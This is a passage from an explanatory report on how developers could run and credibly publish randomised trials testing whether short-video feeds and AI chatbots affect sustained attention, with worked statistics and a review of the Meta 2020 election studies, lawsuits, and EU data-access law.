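(−0.02 + 0.10) / 0.034 = 2.4 and (−0.02 − 0.10) / 0.034 = −3.5

Both test statistics are further from zero than the threshold of 1.645, so the product passes. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −0.08 to 0.04, lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. In the trial by Benítez and colleagues, the 90% interval would be about 0.9 wide, too wide to fit between those limits whatever the result.

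The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,710

or about 945 with the baseline adjustment and 1,350 after allowing for dropout. This assumes that the true effect is exactly zero. If it is −0.03, which is still well within the limits, the chance of passing falls from 80% to about 64%.

A company that wants to claim only that its product does no harm can run just the test against −0.10. That takes about 1,240 people per group, or 680 with the baseline adjustment. The company couldn't claim that the product leaves attention unchanged, because this test doesn't rule out a benefit.

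A very large trial can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. With 10,000 people per group, a loss of 0.03 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to −0.01. The company should report that the product lowers scores slightly, by less than the limit it set, and give the number so that readers who think the limit was too generous can judge it.

#### People who ignore their assignment make a product look safe

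When participants ignore their assignment, a trial is less likely to detect harm, and a product is more likely to pass an equivalence test. *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials* reports simulations of trials that test whether one treatment is no worse than another. When 90% of simulated participants didn't stick to their assigned treatment, the chance of wrongly approving a worse one rose from 2.5% to as much as 10%.

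The risk of wrongly declaring the feed harmless can be larger than that. Suppose watching as usual lowers attention by 0.20 compared with watching an hour less, but the less-use group cuts its viewing by only a quarter of the planned hour. The groups would then differ by 0.05, and a trial with 945 people finishing in each group would have about a 43% chance of declaring the feed harmless.

The company should set the limit for the full change in use and tighten it if people change their use by less than planned. If they make only half the planned cut, the limit for the comparison between groups becomes 0.05, and the company needs to recruit about 5,400 people per group instead of 1,350. The company should also state in advance how small a change in use would make the trial inconclusive.

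### Keeping the comparison fair

Practice effects are the easiest problem to handle. Everyone takes a practice session before the baseline test, and all three groups follow the same schedule. Each test uses a new random order of pictures, so nobody can learn when a mountain will appear.

Expectations are harder to equalise. The company can truthfully tell the usual-product and altered-product groups that it is comparing versions, without hinting at which might be better. People in the less-use group, however, know what they are giving up. The company can reduce this difference with an active control, by paying the usual-product group the same amount for an equally demanding daily task, such as writing a diary each evening. It should also ask all participants how they expect each outcome to change.

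People may also switch to rival products. Suppose the less-use group cuts an hour a day from the company's feed but spends 45 minutes of it on a competitor's. If the two feeds affect attention equally, the trial tests the effect of cutting only 15 minutes, and it would need 16 times as many people to detect that effect as it would for a full hour. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* explains that when one group can get the other group's treatment, the result can be biased in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. The payment therefore covers short video in any app, and the logs have to cover the whole phone. In the friend-group trial, the researchers plan to bar social media on computers and tablets too.

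Uneven dropout can hide harm even in a huge trial. Suppose 25% of the less-use group and 35% of the usual-product group leave, and the extra leavers have attention half a standard deviation below average. The average score of those who remain in the usual-product group will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high, which would hide most of a real loss of 0.10. Adjusting for baseline scores removes some of this error. Paying people to take the tests whether or not they kept to their assignment, and continuing to test those who quit the app, helps more. The company should also recalculate the result assuming the missing people did badly.

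### Consent, children and vulnerable users

Participants in this trial need to know what the tests measure, what the logs record and that they can leave at any time. Users who accept an app's terms haven't knowingly agreed to let the company link their attention scores to everything they do on their phones. For the feed, the company needs to log only the minutes spent in each app. For the chatbot, software can classify requests as asking for hints or for answers, and the company needn't keep the text of the requests.

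Asking for consent affects who takes part. Mitchell and colleagues note that long studies of chatbots are biased towards people willing to join them, who may also use a chatbot differently because they know researchers are recording their use. The company can check for selection bias by comparing volunteers' past use with that of users who declined, as long as it uses only totals for those who declined.

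A company shouldn't assume that results from adults apply to children. A trial with children should only offer some of them less use or a gentler version, with a parent's consent and the child's agreement. It shouldn't assign any child to use the product more than they already do. Attention scores rise quickly between the ages of 10 and 16, so the trial should randomise children within narrow age bands.

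The company should recruit enough users who struggle to stop using the product to analyse them separately. If they make up 10% of users, a trial with 865 people per group will include about 87 of them in each, and the estimated effect on them will be uncertain by about 0.22 standard deviations either way. Some may find the break distressing, particularly if they use a chatbot for company. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people reacted to losing a chatbot with something like grief, and in which advance warning made the loss easier. The researchers should tell participants the date of the break from the start and give them a person to contact.

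### Many outcomes, one main claim

The protocol measures one primary outcome and at least four others at two time points in three groups, so some results could easily be significant by chance. The primary outcome can be tested at the 5% threshold because the company chose that outcome in advance, but the others need a stricter threshold.

The Holm method is a simple way to correct for testing several outcomes, and the study that logged social media time used it for its comparisons. Suppose a developer's four secondary outcomes have p-values of .004, .015, .03 and .20. The developer compares the smallest with .05/4, or .0125, and the next with .05/3, or about .017, and both pass. The third has to be below .05/2, or .025, and it fails, so the developer stops there. Only two of the four results count as findings, although three were below .05.

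### Reading three possible results

The table shows invented results for a trial that about 950 people in each group finished. Each number is the score of the group that used the product as usual minus the score of the group that used it less, in standard deviations, so a negative number means the group with usual use did worse. Each number is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction.

| | d-prime in week eight | d-prime after the break | Self-reported focus, weeks one to eight |
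|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed, result A | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Chatbot, result B | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Video feed, result C | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.30 |

In result A, people who kept watching as usual had worse sustained attention, and the difference disappeared after two weeks without the feed. The interval after the break runs from −0.08 to 0.06, so any lasting effect is smaller than the limit. If the company announced only its primary outcome, the announcement would be true but would mislead users, most of whom never take a two-week break. The company should report that the feed lowers sustained attention while people keep watching at that level. It should then check the logs for late-night viewing, because lost sleep might be the cause.

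Companies are most likely to misreport Result B. The interval after the break runs from −0.13 to 0.01. It includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes losses larger than 0.10, so the chatbot fails the equivalence test. The trial is inconclusive, though the data suggest harm. The company could repeat the trial with several times as many people, or with three test sessions at each point, and avoid marketing the chatbot as safe in the meantime.

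In result C, people who cut down felt much more focused but scored the same on the test. They may have felt better because they expected to, or they may have had fewer interruptions during the day, with no change in how well they could concentrate in a quiet room. The logs and the texted questions can help separate these explanations. If the less-use group switched between apps less often and reported fewer interruptions, the second explanation is more likely. If neither changed, and the people who had expected the most improvement reported the most, the first is more likely. In either case, a company selling a setting that limits viewing could advertise that its users felt more focused, but not that the setting had improved their ability to concentrate.

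## Why would outsiders believe a developer's result?

A developer could follow that protocol exactly and still convince nobody. The company would decide who gets which version of the product, hold the logs and test scores, and choose whether to publish. It would also have a financial stake in the result. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion. If revenue falls in proportion to the time people spend, cutting use by a tenth in response to a trial would cost Meta about $20 billion a year, while the trial itself would cost perhaps $1 million.

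YouTube staff described this conflict in a 2019 strategy paper, writing that encouraging more frequent daily use was "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing". The passage appears in *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, and a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent quotes almost the same line from a court filing.

A company that sells a chatbot by subscription has mixed incentives. Long conversations raise its computing costs, but a customer who can no longer work without the chatbot is unlikely to cancel. Critics can also have a stake in the result. For example, a law firm suing a platform gains from a finding of harm.

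### Academics inside Meta

The closest precedent for an outside check is a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University chose 15 other academics to work with Meta's researchers. The team studied politics, not attention, but one experiment changed the feed in the same way as the altered-product group in the protocol. In that experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned consenting users to the usual algorithmic feed or to one with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

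Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube. Their polarisation, political knowledge and turnout did not measurably change.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid some users $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. They paid the control group $25 to do so for one week, so that both groups had a similar experience of signing up and quitting. An attention trial could use a similar control group. The sample was far from typical, though. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 19,857 of them, about one in 530, reached the main analysis.

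The academics took no pay from Meta and registered their analysis plan before they had any data. They had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for more than 500 hours as its official rapporteur. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but described their independence as "independence by permission". In an interview with Hendrix (2023) for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said this was because Meta paid for the research, and the academics never held the raw data on individual users and couldn't invent new versions of the feed to test. They could check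 the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

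Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. The advice may have been innocent, since these experiments were also the quickest to analyse, but the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't the problem.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

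Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these "break-glass" changes, which altered the control group's feed.

This matters most for Guess and colleagues' finding that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

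Suppose the chronological feed scores 100 for untrustworthy content and the algorithmic feed scores 59, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's score by 24% throughout the experiment, the score without them would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78, and the gap would have been 22%. But the drop began around election day and affected only about 51 of the 91 days, so the gap without the changes would have been about 32%. The 22% and 32% estimates are rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

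Guess and colleagues partly answered this in their original paper, where they acknowledged that results might differ with another ranking system. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison of the two feeds people received that autumn, but it can't show how the chronological feed compares with Meta's ranking in an ordinary month, which many readers wanted to know.

Preregistration didn't prevent the problem, because the plan restricted the researchers but not the platform. The same thing could happen in an attention trial. Suppose a feed normally lowers d-prime by 0.10 standard deviations, and the company sends fewer alerts during the trial, which halves the harm. The researchers would correctly report a loss of 0.05, but the company might bring the alerts back the day the trial ended. The company should freeze the control group's version, or send an outside body a dated log of every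 change to ranking and alerts.

### Research that came out through lawsuits

Companies also study compulsive use privately. When Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, faulty redactions exposed about 30 pages of internal material. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) report in *States probed TikTok for years* that TikTok's own research linked compulsive use to a loss of analytical skills, memory formation and contextual thinking. The link was a correlation, and they give no sample size or method. TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context.

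Some of Kentucky's claims go beyond what the documents show. TikTok had worked out that people form a habit after 260 videos. Kentucky's investigators concluded from this that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. That conclusion assumes every video lasts eight seconds (260 × 8 = 2,080 seconds) and treats a habit as an addiction.

The material also includes TikTok's test of a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use. Their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or 1.4%. According to Allyn and colleagues, the company judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. Outsiders who knew only that the tool existed could not have known how little it reduced use.

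Meta's best-known example is Project Mercury, a 2020 study with the survey firm Nielsen. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the study, drawing on a brief by school districts that are suing the platforms. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work, and the brief alleges that the company internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about it. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed.

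Participants' expectations may well have influenced their answers, but Meta could have repeated the study with an active control. It abandoned the study instead, and leaving the question open suited the company.

None of this disclosed research seems to have tested sustained attention. Lawyers also chose the documents to win cases, so the documents are a poor guide to what the companies' research found overall.

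### What the courts have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said social media had addicted her as a child. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The woman's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

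Federal cases ran in parallel. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat before trial (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). The states' separate case against Meta went to trial in August 2026 but was settled before it finished. Ortutay reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, to set a hard cap on children's daily use and to stop push notifications during weekday school hours. Another trial, against Meta and Snap, had reached jury selection on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

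These verdicts and settlements provide little evidence about attention, because a jury considers whether a company's conduct harmed a particular person, and a settlement may reflect legal risk more than scientific evidence. But the cases changed what companies stand to lose by hiding results.

### Legal routes to the data

The European Union has the strongest access law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks to society, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

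This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Those rules list A/B test results as an example of data researchers could request. A platform can object on security or trade-secret grounds, but it has to propose another way of providing the data. The larger limitation is that Article 40 covers data a company already has, so researchers can't request attention scores from a company that has never measured attention. The article also doesn't entitle them to run a trial.

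The Commission has also acted on access to public data, a simpler right under the same article. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

The act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own designs every year. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this rule. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system, and said TikTok had not properly considered signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings and has a chance to reply to them. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

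Lawmakers wrote the act for platforms and search engines, so it is less clear how far it applies to chatbots. A chatbot's search feature may count as a search engine, but many conversations about homework or work involve no search.

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, but it doesn't have to share them with researchers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation, which was still expanding at the end of that month. The subpoenas reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, which might include a study of attention if either company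 has one.

The FTC can also act against advertising claims, as it did in the Lumosity case, but it has no claim about attention to challenge if the company makes none.

### What would make a result credible?

No single safeguard covers everything that a developer controls.

| Safeguard | Problem it prevents | What it doesn't prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choosing outcomes or exclusions after seeing the data | Unregistered trials, and changes to the product | A few days' work |
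| Registered report | A journal rejecting a dull or unwelcome result | The company withdrawing before the end | Months of review before the trial |
| Outside custody of randomisation and scores | Moving or dropping participants, or looking at results early | The company delivering a gentler product during the trial | Contracts, security and staff |
| Duty to publish | Hiding harmful results | Slow or vague reporting | Legal and commercial risk |
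| Replication by a rival or regulator | Errors and bias in the first team's work | Disagreement because the product has changed | A second full trial |

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports with ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

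A duty to publish matters because a company could otherwise run several trials and publish only those that pass. Suppose a product lowers attention by exactly 0.10, the limit in the equivalence test. A single trial would wrongly pass it about 5% of the time, but ten trials would give the company a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one pass. A public register that lists every trial before its first participant joins would reveal the trials the company didn't publish.

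If a university had custody of the trial, it would randomly assign participants to groups, using codes instead of names. The company would turn on the assigned version of the product for each code and report the minutes of use. Participants would take gradCPT on the university's server, so the company would never hold the scores. They would also upload screenshots of their phones' usage reports to check the company's logs. The university would publish the results without needing the company's approval.

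Social Science One, an earlier partnership between academics and Facebook, tried something similar for access to data. According to its *Facebook Project FAQ*, charitable foundations paid for the academics' work, and Facebook could reject proposals or publications only for breaking the law or endangering privacy. If Facebook withheld relevant data, the academics had to announce it. But they could only announce gaps they noticed, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given them left out about half of its American users.

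Companies can fairly object that outside custody of the data exposes private information. Attention scores linked to viewing records would be sensitive, and employers or insurers might want them, so the university should receive only coded identities and minutes of use. The trade secret objection is weaker, because the trial compares how versions of a product affect people. Outsiders need to know when the ranking code changed, but they don't need to see it.

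Replication by a rival or regulator is the most persuasive safeguard, but products change quickly. *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* summarises a critique by the political scientist Kevin Munger, who argues that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat studies of them. He would rather have regulators compel platforms to investigate and disclose their own effects. Companies now have a reason not to look for harm, because opponents can use the resulting documents in court. Requiring every large company to test would remove the advantage of not looking, though not the conflict of interest.

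### What AI developers have published

No AI developer seems to have published a test of whether its product changes sustained attention, or promised to publish one regardless of the result. Some have published work on related questions.

The clearest example of a developer publishing an unflattering result is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial released in January 2026 by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. In the trial, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without help, the assistant group averaged 50% and the others 67%. With about 26 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the quiz tested what people had just learned, not how long they could concentrate. OpenAI staff also worked with MIT on the four-week trial of loneliness and dependence by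 Fang and colleagues.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't judge ChatGPT by time spent, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic said it didn't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Outsiders can't check either statement from the company's description of its aims, but they could check whether a developer kept a promise to measure users' unaided performance before and after a set period of use, with the threshold for harm and the publication date fixed in advance.
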